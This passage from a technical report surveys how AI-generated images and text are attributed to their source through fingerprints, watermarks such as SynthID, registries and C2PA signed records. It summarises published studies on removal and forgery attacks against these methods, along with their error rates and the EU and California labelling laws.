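On the same 12 generators, SPRINT was right 99.2 per cent of the time. Attackers who guessed the key evaded it in 0.5 per cent of attempts and forged a source in 0.1 per cent. Attackers who used the substitute classifier did little better, at 1.0 and 0.2 per cent. SPRINT was also right 98.8 per cent of the time in distinguishing six versions of one GAN that differed only in how many pictures they were trained on and how those pictures were varied during training. Attacks on this task succeeded in less than 1 per cent of attempts.

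These figures aren't directly comparable with the white-box results for older methods, because the attackers in those tests had the actual detector. The closest comparison is an attacker who has learned all 32 secret positions. That attacker evaded SPRINT 69 per cent of the time and forged a source 37 per cent of the time. Knowing eight positions hardly helped, but knowing 16 raised evasion to 16 per cent.

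Hiding part of an existing fingerprint was much less effective. When the researchers hid about half of the 63 measurements in the wave-pattern method, the attack using a substitute classifier still evaded it 92 per cent of the time. The attack did not require access to the measurements, because the substitute classifier was trained on the pictures themselves.

SPRINT can also check whether a picture came from a claimed generator, as an auditor would need to do. It accepts the claim if that generator's error is below a threshold. With thresholds that accepted 95 per cent of pictures that did come from the claimed generator, SPRINT wrongly accepted 2.2 per cent of pictures from the five other versions of the same GAN, although it had not been trained on any pictures from those versions. Most of the mistakes involved a few pairs of very similar versions.

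The evidence covers only faces, and the attackers could not query the real detector. Perceptual hashes became much easier to evade once attackers had enough queries, so a public service that answered every upload might be much weaker than these results suggest. Yao and Juarez also didn't test whether someone could alter a picture to pass the check for a claimed source. Because every generator needs its own network, they recommend SPRINT for a limited set of known generators, not for arbitrary pictures from the internet.

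### Generators that are not on the list

New generators appear constantly, so a fixed list of candidates soon goes out of date. Retrieval makes the list quick to extend. *Attribution as Retrieval* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) introduced LIDA, in which an investigator keeps a database of one to ten sample pictures from each generator. LIDA discards most of a picture's visible content by keeping only the three least significant of the eight bits in each colour value. It then finds the most similar sample in the database and reports that sample's source. To add a generator, the investigator adds samples from it and briefly retunes the system.

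On a test set of real photographs and images from eight generators, LIDA's closest match was correct 40.4 per cent of the time with one sample per source and 54.0 per cent with ten, compared with 11.1 per cent for random guessing. On another collection, it reached 62.3 per cent with ten samples. It nearly always recognised BigGAN, an older GAN, but often confused Stable Diffusion with close relatives. When it only had to tell real photographs, GANs, Midjourney and other diffusion models apart, it was correct 88.7 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues tested compression and blurring but no deliberate attacks.

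The patch classifier has since done better with equally few examples. With ten pictures per source, it reached about 72 per cent on the first of those test sets, according to *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images*. In the same study, LIDA scored only 24.0 per cent on the 25 generators and 17.7 per cent on the 27, so retrieval currently does poorly when there are many similar candidates.

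A system can also answer "unknown" when no candidate fits well. According to *Unknown Aware AI-Generated Content Attribution* (2026), this prevents overconfident mistakes, but such methods focus on classifying known generators correctly and do less to improve performance on difficult new ones. Their performance also depends on which generators are missing from the candidate list. In *Supervised Contrastive Learning for Few-Shot AI-Generated Image Detection and Attribution* (2025), accuracy on known generators was close to 100 per cent for every split into known and unknown generators except one, where it was 89.8 per cent.

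Fine-tuned models are especially difficult. When the patch classifier was trained on 17 generators and tested on ten new ones, it was worst at rejecting fine-tuned versions of the training generators, and confidently attributed their images to a related generator from the training set. This is a mistake if the goal is to identify the exact model, but useful if the goal is to identify its family.

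Chen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprints Run in the Family*, set out to identify families. Their method, LineagePrint, examines a set of k pictures that all came from one generator. It measures the features φ(x) that best separate known generators, averages them over the set, and subtracts the average m for a pool of generated pictures that have been compressed or resized in the same way:

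f(S) = (1/k) Σ φ(x) − m, for x in S.

Averaging reduces the influence of each picture's content, and subtracting m removes the effect of the processing. If the result is too far from every known fingerprint, LineagePrint reports an unseen generator. In tests with 12 known generators, 29 unseen models and eight pictures per set, a set from an unseen model looked less familiar than a set from a known generator 89 per cent of the time.

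Lightly modified or merged models usually kept the family fingerprint, and LineagePrint traced 551 of 576 sets from them to the base model. It traced only 1 of 360 sets from models heavily fine-tuned to a new visual style. Models with the same architecture don't necessarily share a fingerprint. Playground v2 has the same architecture as SDXL, but its developers trained it from scratch, and its fingerprint was as far from SDXL's as from those of two older Stable Diffusion families.

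The decoder sometimes affects attribution more than the rest of the model does. When Chen and colleagues replaced only the decoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the one from version 2.1, LineagePrint attributed all 24 sets to version 2.1. But images from three newer families kept their original attribution after passing through another family's encoder and decoder, so the trace in those families must come partly from other components.

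An investigator who relies on such a match needs several pictures known to share a source, which a single anonymous post doesn't provide. Even a correct match may lead only to the company that released the base model if the pictures came from a version that someone else had modified.

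## Do watermarks attribute content more reliably?

A watermark usually identifies an image's source more reliably than a passive fingerprint does, provided that the image's generator added one and nobody has tried to remove or copy it. The provider can design the watermark to survive ordinary editing and to be distinctive enough that unmarked images almost never match it by chance. But attackers have removed or faked many of the watermarks that researchers have tested.

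### How recovered bits become a verdict

Many image watermarks carry a short binary message. In HiDDeN, a research system that Zhou and colleagues use as an example, an encoder hides a string of bits in a picture by making small changes, and a decoder tries to read them back. Its developers trained the two neural networks together and distorted the pictures between encoding and decoding, so that the encoder learned to hide bits that survive editing without visibly changing the picture. Systems like this typically carry fewer than 100 bits. Other methods, such as Tree-Ring, add the mark while the generator is making the picture.

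The decoder returns a string of bits even for an unmarked picture, so the verifier counts how many of them differ from the provider's message. Suppose the message has 48 bits and the verifier tolerates up to 7 errors. If each bit recovered from an unmarked picture has an even chance of agreeing with the message, the false-positive rate is

P(errors ≤ 7) = Σₖ C(48, k) / 2⁴⁸ ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁷, for k from 0 to 7,

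or about one in 3.2 million. If ordinary editing flips each bit of a marked picture with a probability of 10 per cent, the verifier will still recognise about 90 per cent of edited copies.

Coin tosses are a better model for watermarks than for some perceptual hashes, because the provider can choose its watermark message at random. With those hashes, similar pictures produce similar bits. Each bit of a random message has an even chance of agreeing with the decoder's output, however lopsided that output is. But the coin-toss calculation gives an average over all possible messages, and the provider uses only one. If the decoder returns similar strings for most unmarked pictures, an unlucky message could match far too many of them, so the provider still has to test its message on real photographs.

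### Naming the provider or the user

A provider can put the same message in every picture, which identifies only the provider, or give each user a different message, which can also identify the user. WOUAF gives each user a different message by giving them a slightly different copy of the model. With per-user messages, however, the verifier has to compare the recovered bits with every user's message, and each comparison is another chance of a false match. The table extends the example to a million users with random 48-bit messages.

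| Errors allowed | Edited copies recognised | Unmarked picture matches the provider's single message | Unmarked picture matches at least one of a million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13% | 1 in 239 billion | 1 in 239,000 |
| 5 | 65% | 1 in 146 million | 1 in 147 |
| 7 | 90% | 1 in 3.2 million | about 1 in 4 |
| 10 | 99% | 1 in 32,000 | almost certain |

A tolerance of 7 errors works well for identifying the provider, but it would link about a quarter of unmarked pictures to an innocent user. Reducing the tolerance to 2 errors nearly eliminates these false matches but misses most edited copies. A longer message would help, though it is harder to hide in a picture and recover intact.

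In the largest deployed systems, a match identifies only a company, not a user. OpenAI tells people who use its checker that a result doesn't show who created the content or why. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) says that neither the watermark nor its key contains information about the user, their organisation or their chats.

### Why text is harder to mark

Text leaves less room for a watermark than a picture, which has hundreds of thousands of colour values that software can adjust without anyone noticing. A language model can vary its words only where several would do equally well. Claude's watermark, a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, uses those choices. When "overcast" and "grey" would both fit, a model normally picks between them with a random number. The watermark instead derives that number from a secret key and the few preceding words. Readers see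 nothing unusual, but someone with the key can check whether the word choices fit it more often than chance would predict.

A simplified example shows why length matters. Suppose that a free choice agrees with the key half the time in unmarked text and 60 per cent of the time in marked text. After n such choices, marked text has about 0.1n extra agreements, while chance typically shifts the count by about 0.5√n. The signal therefore stands out by

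0.1n / (0.5√n) = 0.2√n standard deviations.

That is one standard deviation after 25 choices, which is weak evidence. After 400 choices it is four standard deviations, which unmarked text would reach about once in 30,000 tries. The EU's code of practice on marking AI content leaves out text shorter than 200 tokens, according to the United Nations University.

Some long texts also allow few choices of words. As Anthropic explains, the word after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia" has to be "Mathematica", so the watermark cannot influence it. Much computer code is similarly constrained. If Claude corrects only the grammar and punctuation of a person's essay, only the corrections can carry the watermark, and there may be too few of them for it to be detectable.

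Paraphrasing replaces marked choices with new ones. In the example, if a paraphrase halved the extra agreements, the detector would need 1,600 choices instead of 400 to be equally confident. Similarly, Kirchenbauer and colleagues found, according to Adobe's summary, that a watermark could survive paraphrasing by people or machines, but that detecting the weaker signal sometimes required much more text. Anthropic acknowledges that a complete rewrite removes the watermark.

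Some newer schemes mark whole sentences instead of individual words, which makes them less sensitive to changes in wording. But Huo, Qu and colleagues (2026) say in *SAMARK* that rewriting a whole paragraph can still defeat them because it changes the order of the sentences. Word-level marks do worse. In tests, Milis and colleagues removed most of them by rephrasing the text with a language model.

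It is hard to judge how much weight a text match deserves. In August, The Next Web (2026) reported that Anthropic had published no false-positive or false-negative rates for its watermark. A teacher who received a positive result could not know how often the test wrongly flags students' own work. OpenAI began watermarking ChatGPT text in the EU in October and is giving researchers access to its detector first. Its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking and detection as "early technologies with significant limitations". Stellman's *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (2026) reports that most people still could not test a text for Claude's watermark in late November.

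### SynthID in use

SynthID is Google DeepMind's family of watermarks for images, video, audio and text. Google introduced it in 2023 and had marked more than 20 billion items by the time it published *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*. Constantin (2026) reported in *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* that the total had passed 180 billion images and videos, plus 240,000 years of audio, by October 2026.

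Google's public descriptions of its image watermark are general. The software embeds the signal in the pixels of images and video and in the frequencies of audio, according to the detector's FAQ, as described in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026). A screenshot copies those pixels, so the signal can survive even when the labels stored alongside the picture in its file are lost.

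OpenAI adopted the SynthID watermark for images in May 2026 and for audio in July. *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that the company uses the watermark alongside signed metadata, a record stored in the file, because metadata can hold more detail but is easier to lose. Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao also use SynthID, and Google expects to support Apple's content soon.

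Google opened its detector to the public in October 2026, announcing it on 7 October in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026). Journalists and researchers had been able to test an earlier version since May 2025. Anyone with a Google, OpenAI or Apple account can now upload an image, video or audio file and check it for marks from all four companies. Previously, Google's Gemini app recognised only Google's marks and OpenAI's website recognised only OpenAI's, according to *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026).

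The best published figure for SynthID's accuracy comes from its developers. In an October 2025 paper that Rijo cites, DeepMind researchers tested SynthID-O, a version for outside partners. It detected 99.72 per cent of marked images after the most damaging edits in their tests, at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. The next best method detected 83.37 per cent. The methods tested in *ImageAttributionBench*, which identify an image's generator without a watermark, were right less than half the time on average when images had been edited. The tests were different, so the size of the gap means little, but a watermark clearly has an advantage when the provider cooperates.

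A false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent would still be high for a public service that checks large numbers of unmarked images. Google's public detector may use a stricter threshold, since its FAQ describes false alarms as very rare, but Google has not published the detector's false-positive rate.

### What a result leaves open

A negative result means that the detector found no clear SynthID signal, which doesn't show that a person made the file. The file may come from a generator that doesn't use SynthID, or from a company that hadn't yet adopted the watermark. OpenAI says that some of its products and export formats may not add a mark, and that compression, cropping, noise or format conversion can weaken one. An audio clip may also be too short for the detector to find a mark. OpenAI therefore draws no conclusion about whether its tools made a file when its checker finds nothing.

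Suppose that an editor thinks a picture is as likely to be synthetic as real, and that 60 per cent of synthetic pictures of this kind carry a detectable mark. If the detector finds nothing, the probability that the picture is synthetic falls from 50 per cent to

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) ≈ 29 per cent,

ignoring the rare false alarms. That is useful but far from proof. If the editor suspects a deliberate deception, the result says even less, because a deceiver can simply choose a generator that adds no mark.

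Ordinary edits can also make checkers miss AI-generated images. According to Constantin, Reuters found in July 2026 that Meta's checker, which uses a different system, missed cropped images from Meta's own generator.

A positive result is more informative but still ambiguous. SynthID's detector reports that a file was "made or edited" with AI without distinguishing between the two, so a lightly retouched photograph can get the same message as a fully generated image. For video and audio, the detector can indicate which segments carry the watermark, but for images it reports only whether a watermark is present. It also displays a warning that the file may have changed since the watermark was added.

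### Removing the mark

UnMarker attacks image watermarks by altering the image and needs no access to the detector, so a provider can't stop it by keeping the detector private or limiting the number of checks. In tests, such an attack usually counts as successful if the detector no longer finds the watermark and the image still looks good.

Goonatilake and Ateniese (2026) point out in *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* that an attacker often wants to do more than remove the watermark. Someone who spreads a fake political picture, for example, wants it to pass as an ordinary photograph. If the removal attack leaves a recognisable trace, investigators will still have reason to suspect the picture.

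They tested UnMarker and five other attacks, including some that rebuild the picture with an image generator and one based on *Watermarks in the Sand*. For most of the work, they split about 158,000 photographs, artworks and generated images into two halves, left one half alone and ran the attacks on the other. Some attacks needed separate collections because they were slow or worked only with a particular generator. For each attack, the researchers trained a neural network to distinguish its output from ordinary pictures. They applied the same kinds of everyday edits to both groups so that the network could not rely on signs of compression or resizing.

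Each network trained to spot a single attack caught at least 99 per cent of that attack's output, with a target false-positive rate of 1 per cent. A single network trained on all six attacks caught 97.62 per cent. The researchers then examined 750 pictures, 150 from each of five attacks. Only one had lost its watermark, stayed close enough to the original and escaped the network trained to spot its attack. Many attacks that succeed by the usual standard would therefore fail if a defender also checked for signs of removal.

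Pictures that escape one detector can still carry a detectable trace. When the researchers altered the output of one attack specifically to fool the detector, 99.97 per cent of the pictures got past it. A newly trained network then separated those pictures from ordinary ones perfectly.

These results depend on the defender knowing the attack and having examples of its output to train on. Goonatilake and Ateniese do not claim that a network trained on one attack will detect another, or that it will work equally well on other kinds of pictures. A false-positive rate of 1 per cent is much too high for screening everything on a platform, so the test is better suited to an investigator who already has reason to doubt a particular picture.

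Even a correct alarm can show only that someone put the picture through a removal tool, not which company's generator made it. The researchers trained their networks on pictures that had never carried a watermark as well as on pictures that had, so the networks recognise the processing. For one type of cryptographic watermark, nobody without the key can feasibly tell marked pictures from unmarked ones. The researchers show that, for this type, no practical test of the processed picture alone can reveal whether it had a watermark before the attack.

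The traces may also disappear as attacks improve. Under idealised assumptions, Goonatilake and Ateniese proved that an attack could produce pictures statistically identical to clean ones while staying close to the originals. None of the six attacks comes near this, but the proof means defenders can't assume removal will always leave a trace.

SynthID's resistance to deliberate removal is disputed. In April 2026, a developer claimed to have reverse-engineered its image watermark, and Google denied it. The two sides may partly be arguing about different things. Weakening a watermark until the detector misses it requires much less knowledge than learning to create one, and only the second would let someone make a picture of their choice appear to come from Google's AI. To settle either question, an independent tester would need to try the method on many pictures with Google's own detector and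 report how much it damaged the pictures. The EBU, the association of European public broadcasters, notes that internet users have made tools they claim can remove SynthID, but it doesn't report testing them.

### Forging the mark

Zhou and colleagues point out that if someone forges a company's watermark on a harmful picture, the company could face accusations that its safeguards failed. A forger could also attach an artist's name to someone else's work.

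Many watermarks are vulnerable to forgery because they put the same pattern in every picture. A dishonest verifier who knows how to detect the pattern may be able to copy it from one picture to another. An outsider may be able to estimate it from marked pictures without learning the secret key. Saberi and colleagues used marked output from a generator to make detectors flag real photographs. An attacker can also make small changes to a picture that make a neural detector report a mark that isn't there.

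MetaSeal counters copying by tying each mark to the content of its picture. The owner's software describes what the picture shows, signs that description with a secret key, and hides the signature in the picture. If someone moves the signature to a picture of something else, it no longer matches what the picture shows. Verifiers need only the public key, so a dishonest verifier has no secret key to misuse. MetaSeal is also meant to reveal malicious changes as visible damage in the hidden pattern when a verifier extracts it.

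A signature is harder to hide than an ordinary message because every bit has to be right. If a decoder recovers each bit correctly 99 per cent of the time, the chance of recovering a 512-bit signature without any errors is

0.99⁵¹² ≈ 0.6 per cent.

An ordinary watermark would easily tolerate the five or so errors that such a decoder makes on average. MetaSeal's QR-like pattern avoids the problem because it stays readable despite some damage. Zhou and colleagues report perfect recovery of hidden data 88 times as large as the messages in the systems they compared it with.

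A mark tied to the content can still be removed. An attack that rebuilds the picture with an image generator can destroy the hidden pattern, leaving the verifier nothing to check. Zhou and colleagues accept this because a missing mark does little harm to a company or an artist. A missing mark is a much more serious failure for an investigator tracing the source of a damaging fake.

The content description is another possible weak point. It has to stay the same when someone compresses the picture but change when someone alters the picture's meaning. A perceptual hash is a possible choice, but if an attacker forced two different pictures to share a hash, a signature for one would also be valid for the other.

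### What a public detector gives away

Journalists and voters need a public detector to check pictures for watermarks, but attackers can use the same detector to test whether they have removed one. An attack that removes the watermark from only one picture in twenty is of little use unless the attacker can tell which one, and a public detector lets them find out before publishing anything. Someone forging a watermark can likewise discard any picture that the detector doesn't recognise.

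How much a detector helps an attacker depends on how much each answer reveals and how many answers the attacker can get. Milis and colleagues found that yes-or-no answers helped attackers on text watermarks very little, while detailed scores made forgery much easier. But the attack on PhotoDNA by Prokos and colleagues showed that yes-or-no answers can still be dangerous in large numbers.

Google's detector gives only a yes or no for images, but more detail for video and audio. Users have to sign in, and Google limits the number of checks per day and bans bulk checking by software. It also keeps a signature of each upload for 24 hours, according to Rijo. These limits make it harder to run an attack that needs thousands of answers from the detector, though someone with several accounts could get around some of them. They don't hinder attacks such as UnMarker, which need no answers from the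 detector.

OpenAI offers wider access by letting developers build its checker into their own software and letting organisations apply for higher limits. This is useful for a newsroom or platform that handles many files, but each such customer also gives attackers another possible route to the detector. Limiting access to trusted organisations would reduce that risk, but then most people who see a suspicious picture would have to rely on someone else to check it.

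## Can registries and signed records make up for weak fingerprints?

A signed record can reliably show where a file came from only if the file hasn't changed since its maker signed it. If somebody alters the file or strips out the record, an investigator has to find the record again through a watermark or fingerprint, and the result is only as trustworthy as that match. A provider can also keep a registry of everything its model produces, which makes altered copies easier to recognise. But false matches increase as a registry grows, and attackers in tests have evaded these lookups and deliberately caused false matches.

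### Checking a text against everything a model has written

A provider builds a registry by storing a fingerprint of every output. When somebody submits a suspect file, the provider computes the file's fingerprint and searches for a close match. The output carries no mark that an attacker could remove.

Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, proposed this for text because paraphrasing defeated the other detectors they tried. One pass through their paraphrasing model cut detection of a watermark from 100 to 57 per cent. A paraphrase keeps most of the meaning, so a registry can still recognise it. In one version of their method, a neural network turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If y′ is the list for the suspect text and yᵢ the list for the i-th stored output, the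 score is

score = maxᵢ (y′ · yᵢ) / (|y′| |yᵢ|),

which equals 1 for an exact copy. The provider declares a match if the score exceeds a threshold. An older search method called BM25, which ranks texts by the words they share, worked even better than the neural network.

The researchers tested BM25 on two collections of 15 million generated passages each, with the false-positive rate fixed at 1 per cent. It detected 97.3 per cent of paraphrases in a collection based on books and 80.4 per cent in one based on Wikipedia. With only a million passages stored, the figures were 98.3 and 90.0 per cent. BM25 recognised fewer than a quarter of paraphrases cut to 20 words, but did much better on those of about 50 words or more.

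### What a registry needs

Storing the records is the easy part of running a registry. Krishna and colleagues estimated in 2023 that a month of ChatGPT's output would fill about 5 terabytes, and that a laptop could search it in 130 seconds. For pictures, a registry could store 32-byte PDQ hashes, and the hashes of 180 billion pictures would fit in about 6 terabytes.

False matches, which become more likely with every entry added, are a much bigger obstacle. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, say that a service with millions of items needs a false-match rate of one in ten million comparisons or lower. At that rate, a new picture would falsely match about 18,000 entries in a registry of 180 billion. To limit false matches to one lookup in a hundred, the rate would have to be about one in 18 trillion. Their largest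 registry held 98,985 images, far too few to show whether any fingerprint achieves that rate.

The averages also don't show that most of the false matches in that benchmark came from near-copies in a catalogue of product photographs. A registry of AI-generated pictures could have the same problem if many users ask for similar things.

Privacy is harder to protect with a registry than with a watermark, because the provider has to keep something derived from every user's output. Even a service that answers only yes or no reveals a little about what the registry contains. Krishna and colleagues suggest limiting the number of queries and offering the service only to trusted users, such as teachers. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) notes that data-protection law may also restrict how much a company can store.

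A registry records only the outputs of the provider that runs it. If someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, the output is not recorded. An entry can also mislead about authorship. If a model recites the Gettysburg Address, later searches of the registry will attribute Lincoln's speech to the model. Krishna and colleagues recommend also searching the model's training data to catch such cases.

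### Escaping the registry, and planting a match in it

In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues attacked this registry method with repeated paraphrasing. They used 1,000 generated and 1,000 human-written passages of about 300 tokens each. The registry still detected nearly all the generated passages after one paraphrase, but fewer than about 60 per cent after five.

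Some of those passages may have escaped detection because their meaning had changed. In a separate study, human raters judged that 61 per cent of the fifth-round paraphrases preserved the content well. That would be good enough for a spammer, but perhaps not for someone who needs every detail preserved.

Forgery was easier. Sadasivan and colleagues got human-written texts flagged as AI-generated in every attempt, with no access to the registry beyond ordinary use of the model. Anyone who gets the model to closely paraphrase a person's text adds a matching entry to the registry. Their example is a teacher who wants to accuse an innocent student. Watermarks don't have this weakness, because a paraphrase made by the model leaves the original text unmarked. Dating each entry would help a student who could prove that the essay came first, but a registry that only answers yes or no wouldn't reveal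 the date.

### How a file gets its signed record back

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes the main standard for signed records. Microsoft co-founded it in 2021, and more than 6,000 members and affiliates now support the records, according to Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice*. A C2PA record, or manifest, can list a file's maker, the camera or AI tool used, and later edits. It also contains a cryptographic hash of the content. The maker signs the record, and anyone can check the signature and compare the hash with the file.

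If both checks succeed, nobody has changed the content or the record since the signing. The record's statements could still be false, because their accuracy depends on the signer.

The record is easy to lose, because a screenshot doesn't copy it and some social media sites remove it during uploading. C2PA therefore allows a "soft binding", a watermark or fingerprint used to find a stored copy of the record. A watermark can carry an identifier for the record, while a fingerprint has to be compared with those in a registry. In September 2026, C2PA's list of recognised methods had 44 watermarks and nine fingerprints.

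A false match does more damage here than in an ordinary search, because it attaches a genuine record to the wrong picture. Suppose a photograph of a flooded street matches a news agency's picture of a different flood. The viewer sees a valid signature, the agency's name and a date, all correct for the other picture, so checking the signature doesn't expose the mistake. Comparing exact hashes would show a mismatch, but it would also show one for every legitimate copy that a platform has compressed.

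Kazempourradi and colleagues measured how often recovery could work. With false matches held to one in ten million comparisons, the best fingerprint recognised 75.5 per cent of altered images, and the best one licensed for commercial use recognised 65.0 per cent. When a watermark and a fingerprint were tested on the same altered copies, at least one of them succeeded for 69 per cent of images.

The detector for every version of the TrustMark watermark falsely reported a valid message in 5.9 to 15.3 per cent of unmarked images. Kazempourradi and colleagues recommend checking for the specific message recorded for an image instead of accepting any valid one.

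The two methods can also interfere with each other. With ISCC, the only open standard among the nine fingerprinting methods on C2PA's list, adding a watermark changed the fingerprints of 62 per cent of images so much that they no longer matched the originals. A provider that uses both should therefore take the fingerprint after adding the watermark.

C2PA also puts the fingerprint in the record itself, so anyone who reads the record could try to rebuild the picture from it. Kazempourradi and colleagues cite attacks that rebuilt recognisable pictures from PDQ, PhotoDNA and NeuralHash fingerprints. Madden and colleagues attempted this kind of attack on varied photographs, but the results were not recognisable.

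### An early warning about attacks on the lookup

C2PA's early plans favoured computing fingerprints on users' own devices to protect privacy, which would have given attackers white-box access. *ARIA* (Li, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2022) tested what attackers with this access could do to two systems that match pictures to trusted originals.

The first system was meant to find the original of an edited picture so that a viewer could compare the two. It searched a database that included two million stock photographs. It found the right original for 80.1 per cent of edited pictures without an attack, but for none after attackers changed each colour value by at most 8 of 255 steps. A companion network that highlights the edited area also failed under attack, and attackers could make it highlight an area of their choice.

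The second system, by contrast, was meant to refuse to match an edited picture to its original, so that the original's record would not be attached to the edited version. Under attack, its score for keeping edited pictures apart from their originals fell from 81 to 23 out of 100. This failure is the more worrying one for signed records, since it lets an attacker present a doctored picture with a genuine history.

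ARIA, a defence that trains the networks on attacked pictures, raised the first system's success rate to 91.6 per cent without an attack and 85.1 per cent with one. It was less effective against larger changes. In a smaller test, a defended network found 50.6 per cent of originals after changes of up to 16 steps and 9.8 per cent after changes of up to 32 steps.

For the second system, the strongest version of ARIA made it harder to borrow a record, raising the score under attack to 66. But it also made records harder to recover legitimately, and the share of harmlessly altered pictures matched to their originals fell from 66 to 38 per cent.

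### Sixty combinations of evidence

In their study for Microsoft, Young and colleagues asked how far a checker could trust a result when a provider uses all three methods together. They assumed the provider creates and signs its files online, in a secure environment, and keeps linked databases of records, watermark identifiers and fingerprints. Each check can succeed, fail or return an error, and they worked through 60 combinations of outcomes. The table groups these combinations by their strongest evidence.

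| Strongest evidence | Combinations | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Record attached to the file, exact hash matches | 16 | High |
| Watermark leads to a stored record, exact hash matches | 4 | High |
| Watermark leads to a stored record, exact hash doesn't match | 10 | Low |
| Fingerprint match only | 18 | Lowest |
| None of these | 12 | No conclusion |

Only 20 of the 60 reach high confidence, and all 20 depend on the exact hash. A watermark can therefore restore high confidence in a file that has lost its record but is otherwise unchanged. If a platform has also compressed the picture, the watermark may still lead to the record, but confidence drops to low because the checker can't distinguish compression from a meaningful edit.

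Young and colleagues reasoned through the cases without testing them on real files, and some cases are much more common than others, so the 20 in 60 is not a success rate. They expect most files to fall into the last group until more companies adopt C2PA.

Young and colleagues conclude that fingerprinting is "not a viable path to high-confidence validation". In their table, a picture that only a fingerprint can link to a record gets the lowest rating, even if its exact hash then matches that record. A picture linked by a watermark gets high confidence after the same hash check. Their only explanation for the low rating is that the outcome depends on how finely the fingerprint distinguishes pictures, and that a person should review the match. The conclusion is easier to defend for altered copies, because they most need a fingerprint and an exact hash can't rule out a false match for them.

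They still see a use for fingerprints in forensic work on high-risk cases. An investigator can use a match to find an earlier version of a picture, see what has changed, or trace a leak. A fingerprint can also help expose a forged watermark if the watermark links to the record of a picture that looks nothing like the one being checked. This work takes time and money, since a person can review matches only if the database keeps thumbnails or other copies as well as hashes.

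Young and colleagues recommend that public checking tools consider showing only high-confidence results and leave weaker signals to specialists. That would prevent many misleading labels but leave most pictures without a result. Young and colleagues acknowledge that people may come to distrust anything without a record, which could discredit genuine footage of human rights abuses filmed on an ordinary phone.

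### Making the real look fake and the fake look real

A reversal attack uses the checking system to make real content look synthetic or synthetic content look real. For example, an attacker can make a trivial AI edit to a genuine photograph so that it is accurately labeled "AI-modified". Young and colleagues propose showing where the edit was made, with a thumbnail of the original if possible. A viewer who sees that the tool changed only a patch of sky can judge that the rest of the scene is real.

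An attacker can pass off an AI-generated picture as a photograph by giving it a new record signed with a stolen certificate. The signature is valid, so the checker can reject it only if someone has reported the theft and the list of trusted signers is up to date. An attacker can also change the date on a real photograph to make an old disaster look current. This works if the checker displays unsigned metadata, which anyone can edit.

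Signing on a personal device makes such attacks easier. The owner of a PC usually controls all the software on it, including the program that writes the record, and could make that program sign a false statement. Phones are better protected. Young and colleagues think records made on conventional offline devices cannot provide high confidence, and they recommend building secure hardware into cameras. Newer versions of the C2PA standard let a certificate show how secure the signing device was, but viewers benefit only if platforms display that security level clearly.

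Hany Farid, who wasn't involved in the study, thinks industry-wide adoption of its approach would make it much harder to deceive the public, though capable attackers could still get around it. Microsoft has made no binding commitment to follow the recommendations in its own products, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably*.

### What the law requires

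Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way, so that it can be detected as AI-generated or manipulated. The rule took effect on 2 August 2026 for newly released systems. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to comply, so the rule now covers both. Providers that break it risk fines of up to 3 per cent of global revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

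The EU AI Act requires marking to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as technically feasible". Kazempourradi and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't specify a method or a minimum level of performance. The EU's code of practice is meant to give providers a way to comply. A registry alone probably wouldn't satisfy the Act, because storing a fingerprint doesn't mark the output itself.

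California's AI Transparency Act goes into more detail. Young and colleagues set out its timetable in January 2026, when legislators were still considering amendments:

- From August 2026, providers must put a hidden disclosure in AI-generated content, with details such as the provider's name, the system's version and the date. They must also offer users a visible label and give the public a detection tool.
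- From January 2027, large platforms must look for provenance data that follows widely adopted standards, keep it where feasible, and show it to users. Sites that host AI systems may not knowingly offer ones that leave out the disclosures.
- From January 2028, makers of new cameras and recorders sold in the state must let users add provenance data to what they capture.

Both hidden and visible disclosures must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", again to the extent technically feasible. No current method meets that standard without the qualification. A novice can remove a visible label, anyone can remove a signed record by taking a screenshot, and researchers have removed invisible watermarks with little damage to the picture. Young and colleagues expect the most capable attackers, such as states, to defeat all three methods even when providers use the best available versions.

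If regulators and courts interpret "technically feasible" as the best that current technology can do, providers can comply with marks that survive most ordinary handling but not a determined attacker. Neither law, as these sources describe them, limits how often a detector may wrongly flag a real photograph or a person's own writing. A provider could therefore make its marks seem more robust by loosening the match threshold, but the detector would then mislabel more people's work as AI-generated.

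Two of California's requirements could also create new weaknesses. The public detection tool lets attackers check whether their attacks worked, so Young and colleagues recommend safeguards such as multiple watermarks before releasing a detector to the public. The requirement to show data that follows widely adopted standards may cover ordinary, unsigned metadata, in which case a platform could comply by displaying a date or camera model that someone had typed in.

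## How can one model be shown to derive from another?

An examiner who has the weights of two models can usually tell whether one was made from the other by fine-tuning, pruning or merging, because models with different random starting weights almost never end up with matching weights, even when they learn from the same data. But a thief can defeat the simpler tests by rearranging a model's weights without changing its behaviour. Comparing weights also cannot reveal distillation, because the new model learns from the old model's outputs instead of copying its weights.

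### Comparing the weights

The simplest test is to put each model's weights in one long list and calculate the cosine similarity of the two lists. The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. In *HuRef*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that the direction of a language model's weights hardly changes once the model has settled during pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text. Training a model to move away from its original direction damaged it.

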